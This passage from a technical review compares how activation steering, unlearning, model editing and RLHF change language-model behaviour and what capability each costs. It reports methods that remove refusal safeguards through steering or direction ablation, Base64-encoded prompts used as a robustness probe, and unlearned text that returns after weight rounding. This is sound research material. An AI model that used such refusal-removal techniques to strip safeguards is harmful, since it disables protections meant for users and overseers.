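Survival rates differed between models, though the counts are small. Under the one-point budget, four of Mistral's five interventions survived and none of Llama 2's three did. Under the three-point budget, Mistral had the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the highest (12 of 14). But Qwen2.5's interventions also gained the least, averaging 8.1 points compared with 16.3 for Mistral and 16.8 for Llama 2, so a model can look safe to steer partly because steering has less effect on it.

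### Controls for the gain but not for the cost

Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind. Two kinds were the matched random vectors described earlier, which had almost no effect on the target behavior.

The third kind came from the same pairs of answers with shuffled labels, so the answer that counted as showing the behavior was chosen at random in each pair. These vectors also had almost no effect on average, but individual ones sometimes had an effect. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls in 72.5% of cases overall, but in only 53.1% for Llama 3.1. (With 20 controls, that percentile is close to the largest effect among them, and Raj doesn't treat the comparison as a formal significance test.) Shuffling probably leaves some of the real direction in the vector. If 150 of 275 pairs keep their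 labels and 125 don't, the surplus of 25 doesn't cancel out, and rescaling the vector to full length amplifies it.

These controls show that the gain depends on the vector's direction, but Raj didn't run the capability tests with the control vectors, so we don't know whether the capability loss does too. If random vectors of the same length lowered MMLU scores just as much, the loss would be a general effect of disturbing the activations and wouldn't be evidence that the behavior is entangled with anything.

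Some indirect evidence points to a general effect. Across all models and behaviors, the rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream, and the loss on GSM8K had a correlation of 0.572 with the same ratio. The vector's relative length thus predicts much of the damage without any information about which behavior the vector targets.

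### Costs that the protected tests missed

The three-point budget protected performance on three multiple-choice tests but little else. On average, perplexity rose 6.63% and GSM8K accuracy fell 10.24 points, or six or seven of the 64 problems. The GSM8K average covers 56 cases, but it is less precise than that number suggests because every case used the same 64 problems. If those problems were unusually easy to disrupt, all the GSM8K results would overstate the loss.

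Some models also failed to finish some answers. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. Llama 3.1 ran past 4,096 tokens without stopping on 7 of the 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Both interventions had met the three-point budget. The protected tests couldn't reveal this failure because they don't require the model to write anything.

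The gains in free text were uneven too. A language model graded each response from 0 to 4, with higher grades for more of the behavior:

| Behavior | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered both up and down. Steering down reduced refusal, but steering up didn't raise it. Hallucination increased slightly whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like extra mistakes than a changed disposition. The results exclude prompts on which any version of the model failed to stop generating, so they may make Llama 3.1 look better than it is.

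Vectors for increasing or reducing sycophancy also had weaker effects on a new subject. Raj built vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Fourteen of the 16 resulting changes were in the intended direction. Among the nine interventions with a clear gain on the original subject, the median one kept 46.5% of that gain on the other subject. If the capability loss stays the same, the loss per point of behavioral change is then about twice as large. Hallucination vectors transferred better, with clear gains of 3.5 to 9.2 points in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

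The angle between two steering vectors does not reliably predict side effects either. The rank correlation between the cosine and the effect of one behavior's vector on another, reported earlier as 0.290, was similarly weak in all four models, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372.

### A flat stretch and then a sharp fall

Raj's budgets cover fairly gentle steering. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) steers a model increasingly strongly until it breaks down completely.

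Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compare the average features of texts that show a concept with those of texts that don't. They then discard features that are active in a wide range of text, keep the strongest remaining ones, and compute a steering vector that should change them. On Gemma-2-2B, the method scored 0.47 on a combined measure of behavior and coherence that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for CAA. On Gemma-2-9B, the lead was smaller (0.40 to 0.27).

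To measure the loss of capability, Soo and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with this method and three others, including CAA. They scaled all the vectors to the same length before multiplying them by the coefficient. Scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, stayed close to the unsteered model's below a coefficient of 50. They fell steeply between 50 and 150 and were near zero above that. Perplexity on web text began to rise at a coefficient of about 40.

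A score near zero on MMLU is well below the 25% that guessing would give. At these steering strengths the model must have largely stopped giving recognizable answers, so scores at the bottom of the curve reflect broken output and aren't evidence of how much the model still knows. Soo and colleagues describe the text at coefficients above 150 as absurdly incoherent.

The flat stretch is also less certain than it looks. Each score is based on five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 285 in total, so it has a margin of error of up to about 6 points either way. Some of the theories predict a loss that grows with the square of the dose, which would be hard to detect at small doses with so few questions. The average also covers steering vectors for only three concepts (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories). If each vector caused a sudden collapse at a different dose, the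 average would still slope down gradually.

All four methods started to do damage at about the same coefficient. Soo and colleagues suggest that this threshold may be universal, but they added vectors of equal length to the same layer of the same model, so it may just reflect the size of normal activations at that layer. Like the correlation with dose in Raj's study, the shared threshold suggests that the early damage depends more on how far the vector shifts the activations than on what the vector represents.

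Their graphs plot capability against dose rather than behavior change, so they aren't cost curves in the sense used here. A long flat stretch is useful only if the behavior changes within it. Two methods that break the model at the same coefficient can have very different cost curves if one changes the behavior much more before that point.

### Side effects on other dispositions

Siu and colleagues designed the SteeringSafety benchmark to measure what steering does to other safety-related behavior. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias, then tested the models on 18 datasets. If $y$ is a score without steering and $y'$ the score with it, both between 0 and 1, the two main measures are

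$$\text{effectiveness} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{target}}\left(\frac{y'-y}{1-y}\right), \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{other}}\,(y'-y)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the gain as a share of the achievable range, averaged over the target's datasets. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests the model answers, so a high value means that steering removed a safeguard. Entanglement uses the raw changes on all datasets outside the target. Siu and colleagues did not rescale these changes, because a one-point change on a dataset where only one point was available would then count as the largest possible change.

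The measure covers both dispositions and capabilities, and most of the large changes were in dispositions. Scores for social behaviors, which include sycophancy and a preference for particular brands, fell by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgment by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. If language models in general had a built-in link between hallucination and politics, we would expect both shifts to go in the same direction.

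Reasoning was affected much less, but the study's design may partly explain this. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1, which would remove most interventions that do general damage. The multiple-choice questions also required only one token of output, so they would miss losses that build up over a long solution. Without the filter, steering was at least as effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement rose sharply, often more than doubling. Applying the vector only to relevant prompts removed much of that increase, except when the target was bias.

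An earlier version of the paper divides effectiveness by entanglement to compare five methods. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector to them. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratios were:

| Method | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 9.40 | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| DIM | 4.48 | 0.49 | 6.76 |
| CAA | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| PCA | 0.19 | 0.57 | 5.18 |
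| LAT | 0.30 | 0.89 | 8.70 |

A negative ratio means that the target behavior got worse, since entanglement can't be negative. A high ratio can come from a small gain with even smaller side effects. For example, LAT has the best ratio for bias but changed bias only slightly. If side effects grow faster than the gain, weaker steering scores better on any ratio of gain to side effects.

CAA and the other additive methods may have done poorly on refusal because their coefficients were too small. The search covered only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 on normalized vectors. Sharma and colleagues, who also normalized their vectors, needed a coefficient of 28 to change sycophancy by 18 points in a Qwen model of the same size. DIM and ACE avoid this problem because they remove however much of the direction is present and have no coefficient to set. But while both were more than 50% effective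 against refusal in Llama and Qwen, neither was in Gemma, where no setting of DIM passed the filter.

Different vectors for the same target can also have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer unsupported claims. The PCA vector also made the model contradict the text in its prompt less often, but the CAA vector made it do so more often. Reducing unsupported claims can't inevitably cause both effects, so at least part of the entanglement measured by the benchmark comes from the choice of vector.

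### The same gain at different costs

A fairer comparison of methods would hold the behavioral gain constant. Some results in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allow this, although it wasn't the paper's aim. The researchers tested four methods on eight behaviors, each at a single strength, and measured capability on RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (a collection of language tasks).

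For refusal, CAA and a method called ITI often produced nearly the same gain. ITI trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations for the two kinds of answer and steers at right angles to the boundary between them. The table shows changes in percentage points, with capability averaged over the four tests:

| Model | CAA: gain | CAA: capability | ITI: gain | ITI: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
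| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12 | +1.5 | 12 | −11.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 8 | −0.5 | 8 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | −1.8 | 3 | −7.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 16 | +0.3 | 22 | −5.3 |

In both Llama models, ITI and CAA increased refusal equally at the same layer, but ITI reduced capability far more. CAA caused almost no measured loss, so most of ITI's loss came from the crudeness of the method. Someone who had tested only ITI could easily have concluded that refusal is entangled with reading comprehension and factual knowledge. The gains are changes in the average probability of the refusing answer, and they are rough, since refusal accuracy moves in steps of two points, which suggests a test of only about 50 questions. But ITI lost more capability than CAA in all four models.

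Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI's vector overlaps more with directions that matter for capability. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, the cosines were 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA, a very small difference to explain a gap of nearly 13 points. ITI may simply have pushed the activations further.

The results for PCA, which steers along the main direction of variation between the two kinds of answer, are worse but harder to interpret. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered scores by 20 points on RACE, 14 on MMLU and 16 on OpenBookQA, averaged over the eight behaviors. The target behaviors also moved the wrong way, by an average of about 6 points. This last average leaves out corrigibility and hallucination, because their results for this model are identical and probably contain a copying error. The GLUE score rose by nearly 4 points, but it was only about 32% before steering, so the rise is probably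 not a real improvement.

Ding and colleagues used a coefficient of 20 for PCA on most models, although their options included zero, which would have left the model unsteered and done better on both axes. The results show that PCA was a bad intervention at that strength, but another strength might have done less harm. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same coefficient lowered scores on RACE and OpenBookQA by only about 4 points and did not lower the MMLU score.

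They also changed the prompts to see whether the gains would last. Telling the model to play a role, or numbering the options instead of lettering them, had mixed effects. Encoding the questions in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, brought nearly every score close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. These small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions.

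### Are some behaviors consistently cheap to steer?

None of these studies has found a behavior for which steering causes a small capability loss with every method and in every model, or a large loss in all of them. Raj doesn't rank the seven behaviors by capability loss. The two benchmarks each rank several behaviors, but the order changes with the steering method.

The results for refusal come closest to a pattern, but they conflict. In SteeringSafety, refusal was the easiest behavior to change, and removing it with ACE or DIM had a better ratio of gain to side effects than most other combinations. In FaithSteer-BENCH, refusal was the most costly target for ITI in all four models, tied with myopia in Gemma. That ranking disappeared with CAA, which had little cost for refusal in any of the four. With PCA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering for myopia was more costly than steering for refusal. SteeringSafety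 also removed refusals while FaithSteer-BENCH increased them, and there is no reason why both changes should cost the same.

In SteeringSafety, steering changed hallucination little for the capability lost, and in Raj's free-text test hallucination didn't respond properly. Yet CAA changed it by 6 to 14 points in three of the FaithSteer-BENCH models with little capability loss. The difference may come mainly from the tests, because a choice between two prepared answers is much easier to influence than the accuracy of everything a model writes. Sycophancy has the best evidence of a real change in free text, but Raj measured capability on different prompts and didn't report whether steering sycophancy reduced capability less than steering the other behaviors.

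The measured capability loss depends more on the method and steering strength than on the behavior, at least in these models, which all have at most 13 billion parameters. A fair ranking of behaviors would require the same method, an equal gain for each behavior, and capability tests that include long written answers.

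## Cost curves for unlearning and model editing

Unlearning and model editing mostly change what a model knows, not its dispositions. If a model forgets one author's biography and then does worse on questions about other authors, we learn that some facts are hard to separate from other facts. Testing whether facts are also hard to separate from a disposition such as sycophancy requires a cost curve for changing that disposition, such as one that tracks factual accuracy as the model is steered away from sycophancy.

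### What the benchmarks test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained models on all of them, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. The questions the models should still answer cover, from closest to the forgotten material to furthest, other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They conclude that learning and unlearning are "entangled", but they mean that forgetting some authors damaged knowledge of others.

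MUSE uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores word-for-word recitation separately from knowledge of the contents. Recitation is a little closer to a disposition, because a model can answer questions about a chapter without tending to continue its text verbatim. RWKU targets knowledge of real people, such as Stephen King, and also measures how much knowledge of closely related subjects remains. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures hazardous knowledge, so successful unlearning there deliberately removes a capability.

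All four benchmarks therefore test knowledge against other knowledge, but whether a result reflects a change in knowledge depends on the unlearning method. A model that learns to refuse questions about Stephen King will score on RWKU as if it had forgotten him, though only its willingness to answer may have changed.

### Why gradient ascent destroys a model

Lowering the log-probability of the forgotten text, the simplest forget loss, amounts to gradient ascent on the usual prediction error, which reverses ordinary training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a simple classifier to show what goes wrong. If $x$ is the input vector and $p$ the probability of the answer to forget, each step changes the weights for that answer in proportion to

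$$(1-p)\,x$$

The factor $1-p$ is only 0.1 while the model still gives the answer a probability of 0.9, but it rises to 0.99 once the probability has fallen to 0.01. The push to forget therefore gets stronger as less remains to be forgotten. Because it never fades, the weights keep moving at a steady rate, and the model uses the same weights for other inputs.

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried to remove 5% of the TOFU authors this way, the model's score on everything else quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen those authors, then became less like it. Because the cost curve bends back on itself, a researcher who saved only the final model would have missed the best point on the curve.

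Their alternative is negative preference optimization (NPO). If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, the loss and the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent are

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \qquad w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so NPO and gradient ascent push equally hard. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's push falls to 2% of its initial strength when $r$ reaches $10^{-20}$. A 50-token answer reaches that ratio when each token becomes 0.4 times as likely as before. NPO's loss also can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with preventing collapse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO still moves towards collapse, but exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO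 becomes gradient ascent.

In NPO, how strongly training pushes down an answer's probability depends on the answer's length and original likelihood, which have little to do with how well the model has forgotten it. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the answer's length. RMU works on activations instead of output probabilities. It redirects the activations that the forget data produce, and if the target is fixed, the redirection is complete once the activations reach it.

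A gentler unlearning objective can also make the model forget less. In tests on TOFU, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did. Developers can instead keep gradient ascent and add a retain loss. GradDiff does this by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

MASC, the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose, compares the original token at each position in a forgotten answer with the model's most likely alternatives. The loss acts only where the original token still dominates, and training stops when few enough such positions remain. On TOFU, the comparison uses ten alternatives. A token counts as dominant if it has more than 70% of the probability shared among the eleven candidates, and training stops when at most 47.5% of tokens are dominant. For a 40-token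 answer that meets this condition, the chance of reproducing it exactly is at most $0.7^{21}$, or about 1 in 1,800. This bound applies only to the exact wording, so the model could still state the same fact in other words.

### The retrained model as reference

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared these methods on the same hardware and data, using the settings each method's developers recommend. The table gives their results for removing 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from Llama-2 7B. Forgetting in wording is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the true one. Forgetting in probability is 1 minus the probability of the true answer. Utility combines scores on all the retained questions.

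| Model | Forgetting: wording | Forgetting: probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.628 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.601 | 0.852 | 0.613 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.330 | 0.829 | 0.459 |
| GradDiff | 0.598 | 0.792 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.366 | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.362 | 0.713 | 0.516 |
| RMU | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.618 |
| SimNPO | 0.349 | 0.497 | 0.596 |
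| MASC | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.666 |

The retrained model never saw the removed authors, yet its answers still overlap with the true ones by about 0.4, presumably because answers to similar questions share much of their wording. Full forgetting therefore corresponds to a score of about 0.6, not 1. SimNPO moved 56% of the way from the original model's overlap to the retrained model's, GradDiff 99% and RMU only 10%. RMU's small loss of utility is therefore uninformative, because at these settings it removed very little.

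The retrained model is a better reference for the capability cost too. Its utility is 1.5 points below the original's, so a small loss may simply be what removing the data involves, or ordinary variation between training runs. SimNPO's cost is 3.2 points compared with the original model but only 1.7 compared with the retrained one. (Another table in the same paper gives SimNPO a utility of 0.614, which would leave no cost at all against the retrained model.)

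MASC seems to have a capability cost, even though its utility exceeds both references. On questions about the other invented authors, the closest knowledge to the forgotten material, overlap with the true answers fell from 0.981 to 0.899 and the probability of those answers fell from 0.989 to 0.832. The rise in the combined score must have come from the questions about real authors and world facts. SimNPO left knowledge of the other invented authors almost untouched, but it also removed less of the target knowledge. MASC's wording score has the largest standard deviation in the table, 0.142 across runs, and MASC's developers ran the comparison.

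Each row is a single dose, so the table shows no curves. Di Gennaro and colleagues report a short curve for MASC. Comparing the original token with 1,000, 100 or 10 alternatives gave forgetting scores of 0.365, 0.493 and 0.700, while utility stayed between 0.662 and 0.666. Over that range, more forgetting did not reduce the combined score.

Training can overshoot the target of unlearning, which changes how to read any unlearning curve. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) argues that a good curve starts at the original model and moves toward a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Moving past the retrained model doesn't mean better forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several older methods scored well below the retrained model on overlap with the forgotten answers, mostly because their output was nonsense.

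TOFU's measure of forget quality is built around this comparison. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute the ratio

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\hat a}\; P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer to question $q$, the $\hat a$ are five false answers in the same format, and the exponents correct for length. A model that avoids the original phrasing but still favors the truth will have a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one, and its p-value is the forget quality. In the experiments by Di Gennaro and colleagues, MASC reached $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and every other method was below $10^{-16}$, so none of them behaved like the retrained model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a nearly perfect 0.99, but for removing two authors.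 Two authors supply only 40 questions, compared with 400 for twenty authors, and a test with so few questions can miss a substantial difference.

On MUSE, the cost depends heavily on the text. The scores below are for factual questions about the forgotten and the retained material:

| Model | News: forgotten | News: retained | Books: forgotten | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
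| Retrained | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 47.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

NPO without a retain loss collapsed as completely as gradient ascent, so a bounded loss alone does not prevent collapse if training continues long enough. With a KL penalty, NPO lost 1.4 points of retained knowledge on the books and 10.5 on the news, where it also forgot less than half as much as the retrained model. MASC came very close to the retrained model on the books. On the news, it forgot much more than the retrained model and lost 32 points of retained knowledge, which applying it less strongly might have avoided.

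Retraining on the news data reduced the score on the forgotten facts to 32.6 and left the retained facts intact. Some setting of the weights therefore achieves both, so if the class of interventions includes any change to the weights, the extra losses in the table come from the crudeness of the methods. This is the permissive sense of separability that unlimited retraining allows, but here researchers can measure how far practical methods fall short of it, because the benchmark adds the facts in a short final round of training that takes little compute to repeat. For facts from a model's original training data, there is usually no retrained model to compare with.

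### Refusing instead of forgetting

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's disposition to answer questions about a person. It first trains the model to refuse such questions, then uses reinforcement learning to refine which questions it refuses. The model earns a reward for refusing questions about Stephen King and for answering the same kinds of questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling.

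With the new disposition, Llama 3 8B's score on questions about the target fell from 76.9 to 27.7, while NPO and SimNPO lowered it to 40.3 and 40.1. The score on neighboring subjects fell from 87.6 to 73.7, slightly further than with those two methods. General ability hardly changed, with the reasoning score rising from 41.0 to 41.7 and the score on factual questions from 53.7 to 54.8.

The loss near the target probably comes mostly from excessive refusal. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced the J.K. Rowling type of question with questions about another forbidden person, the neighboring score dropped to 23.6, and they describe the model as refusing almost everything. Changing the reward examples could easily teach the model to refuse too widely, but it wouldn't erase that much knowledge of other people.

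To compare whole trade-offs, they plot forgetting against retained knowledge for each method's checkpoints and compute the area under the frontier. They include only checkpoints above a minimum retention, set in turn at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. RULE has the largest area at every minimum. Gradient ascent and SimNPO have zero area once the minimum reaches 0.6.

An invented example shows how much the minimum matters. Suppose method A has three checkpoints and method B has three others:

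| Method | Retained | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 |

If we join the points with straight lines and set the minimum retention at 0.4, the area is 0.195 for A and 0.105 for B. If we raise the minimum to 0.6, B's area stays at 0.105 and A's drops to zero, because A has only one point left and a single point has no width. B was better at every level of retention that both methods reached. A had the larger area in the first comparison only because it also had checkpoints that had lost a lot of knowledge.

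In the main table of the RULE paper, gradient ascent retained 79.8% on neighboring subjects and SimNPO 76.5%, even though their areas fall to zero at a minimum retention well below those figures. This may be because each method's frontier has only a single point, or because the two sets of results come from different training runs. Either way, a zero area doesn't show that a method can't retain 60%.

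Another option is to limit the damage to retained text and compare forgetting among the methods that stay within the limit. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) accept only methods that keep perplexity on retained text below 10. When they removed complete answers from GPT-2 Medium on TOFU, attempts to recover the target succeeded 38% of the time with a method called GRU and 47% with their own method. GRU's perplexity was 79, which exceeded the limit, so their method ranked first. The result is easy to interpret, but it depends on the chosen limit.

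Their experiments also show why facts are hard to remove one at a time. A model that has forgotten "Acme Corp plans to acquire BetaAI for $850 million" may still know that Acme's largest investment this year was about $850 million. Extending the unlearning to such supporting examples reduced leakage by 46 points compared with unlearning only the requested ones. It also raised scores on the retained questions slightly, from 39.1 to 42.4.

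### When forgotten text comes back

Some of the results above with the lowest capability cost came from models that still held the knowledge in their weights. Di Gennaro and colleagues stored the unlearned models at 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory. Rounding the weights can't teach a model the Harry Potter books, but SimNPO's score for reciting them rose from 0 to 71.3, and the score for NPO with a KL penalty rose from 0 to 49.2. The original model, rounded the same way, scored 94.0, and the retrained one scored 14.0. MASC's score stayed at about 0.9.

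Before rounding, NPO with a KL penalty seemed to remove all recitation of the books for a loss of 1.4 points. After rounding, its gain over the original model was 45 points, less than half of what it had seemed. A curve that looks flat may show only that a method can hide text with little loss of capability. Measuring the behavioral gain after trying to recover the text would correct for this. The capability scores should come from the same rounded model, but Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report scores for that model.

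Light retraining is a more demanding check. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite several studies in which simple processing or a little further training recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge. Zhang, Jin and colleagues retrained their model on the forgotten passages and report that it strongly resisted relearning them. This result is harder to interpret for a model that has learned to refuse, because retraining on the passages may restore the knowledge without teaching the model to answer questions about it. Any relearning test also needs a comparison with a model that never knew the facts.

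### Ability after thousands of edits

For model editing, the natural measure of dose is the number of facts changed. If the side effects of successive edits point in unrelated directions, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of edits. If the loss grows with the square of that combined size, ability should decline roughly in proportion to the number of edits. Actual declines are often much more abrupt.

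Studies from 2024 found that editing a model repeatedly could reduce its output to nonsense. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) confirmed this for medical facts. After 100 successive edits with MEMIT, an early method, Llama models produced random punctuation. With AlphaEdit, a newer method designed for sequential editing, the models kept most of their general abilities. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) follows one of the 2024 test protocols, which covers arithmetic word problems, logical inference between sentences and two kinds of factual questions.

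Newer methods have raised the number of edits a model can withstand. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with older methods declined sharply on most general tasks after 5,000 edits, while models edited with its new method stayed close to the unedited model on most of them after 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested up to 30,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. Three methods that normalize each update using statistics from the whole sequence of edits remained largely stable, while the others degraded rapidly.

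These successes may not carry over to other kinds of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, which preserved general ability in Llama 3 8B as edits to single facts accumulated. Eight months later, *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5 7B with longer, free-form passages, and accuracy fell to nearly zero within 500 edits. With ManiEdit's method, accuracy stayed within one or two points of the unedited model's. The model and the type of edit both changed, so either could explain the drop. Each method also did best in the paper that introduced it.

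Most of these studies measure general ability with short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Accuracy near zero on these tasks reflects broken output, as it does in heavily steered models. The tasks could also miss a gradual loss in written mathematics.

Two papers suggest that much of the damage is avoidable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) followed a model through 10,000 edits and found that language understanding declined as the edited weights grew larger overall. Updates designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once kept both language understanding and weight size stable. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general ability collapsed as repeated edits disrupted the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most.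 Protecting these directions substantially reduced the loss in tests of up to 20,000 edits. If the facts were inseparable from general ability, changing how the updates accumulate should not have helped this much.

Some side effects of an edit are correct, however. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing France's capital to Lyon. A consistent model should then stop placing the Eiffel Tower in France's capital, and a test that counts this change as damage would overstate the cost. Luo and colleagues used one editing method and one unlearning method to replace facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, particularly when the edited fact was broad, and it made the models less reliable outside the edited subject. Unlearning usually changed the target fact but failed to update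 the facts that depended on it.

All of these studies edit facts, so even a complete collapse after 10,000 edits is weak evidence about the effects of changing a disposition. Removing a disposition takes a single change that has to work in many contexts, which is closer to training a few attention heads against sycophancy than to correcting thousands of separate facts.

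## Cost curves for targeted fine-tuning

Most measurements of an alignment tax come from fine-tuning, which is also how developers usually change a model's dispositions. In a typical study, researchers compare a model's scores on unrelated tests before and after training it to be more helpful or safer.

### The alignment tax from 2022 on

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences grades the output. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including translation from French and two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP.

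Some of the loss in reading comprehension could come from the format of the answers. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with the expected one. For a question about which age group had the second most people, the expected answer is "25 to 44". The reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct but would score only about 0.4 out of 1. A model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences could easily lose points this way. Ouyang and colleagues also tested with worked examples in the prompt, which should reduce the problem.

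"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested two ways to reverse the losses that reinforcement learning caused on SQuADv2 and DROP. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed both losses at one setting, with very little loss of reward, although the paper's main models still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation. A stronger KL penalty reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored either reading score. The capability lost at a given reward therefore depended on the training method.

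In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked capability loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, during training. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one for the language model to train on. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the cost curve for common sense is negative at first.

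Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit the capability loss from RLHF, such as stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training a low-rank adapter. All of them reduced the loss, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. In one test on Zephyr-7B-β, a version that averaged different layers in different proportions beat the fully trained model on both win rate against GPT-4 (9.32% versus 8.10%) and reading score (38.93 versus 37.47). These improvements are small, but they suggest that the fully trained model did not have the best possible trade-off.

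The reward also affects the alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a drop of about 12.3 points in one comparison on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. Removing any component of the hand-designed reward increased the tax.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained three of them, all with 32 billion parameters and derived from the same Qwen model, to refuse harmful requests. It used two sets of 1,000 examples and trained all the weights for five passes over each set. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the single line "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model thinks at length about the request before refusing.

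They then gave each model 1,000 new harmful prompts and used a moderation model to classify the answers as harmful or not. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
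| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
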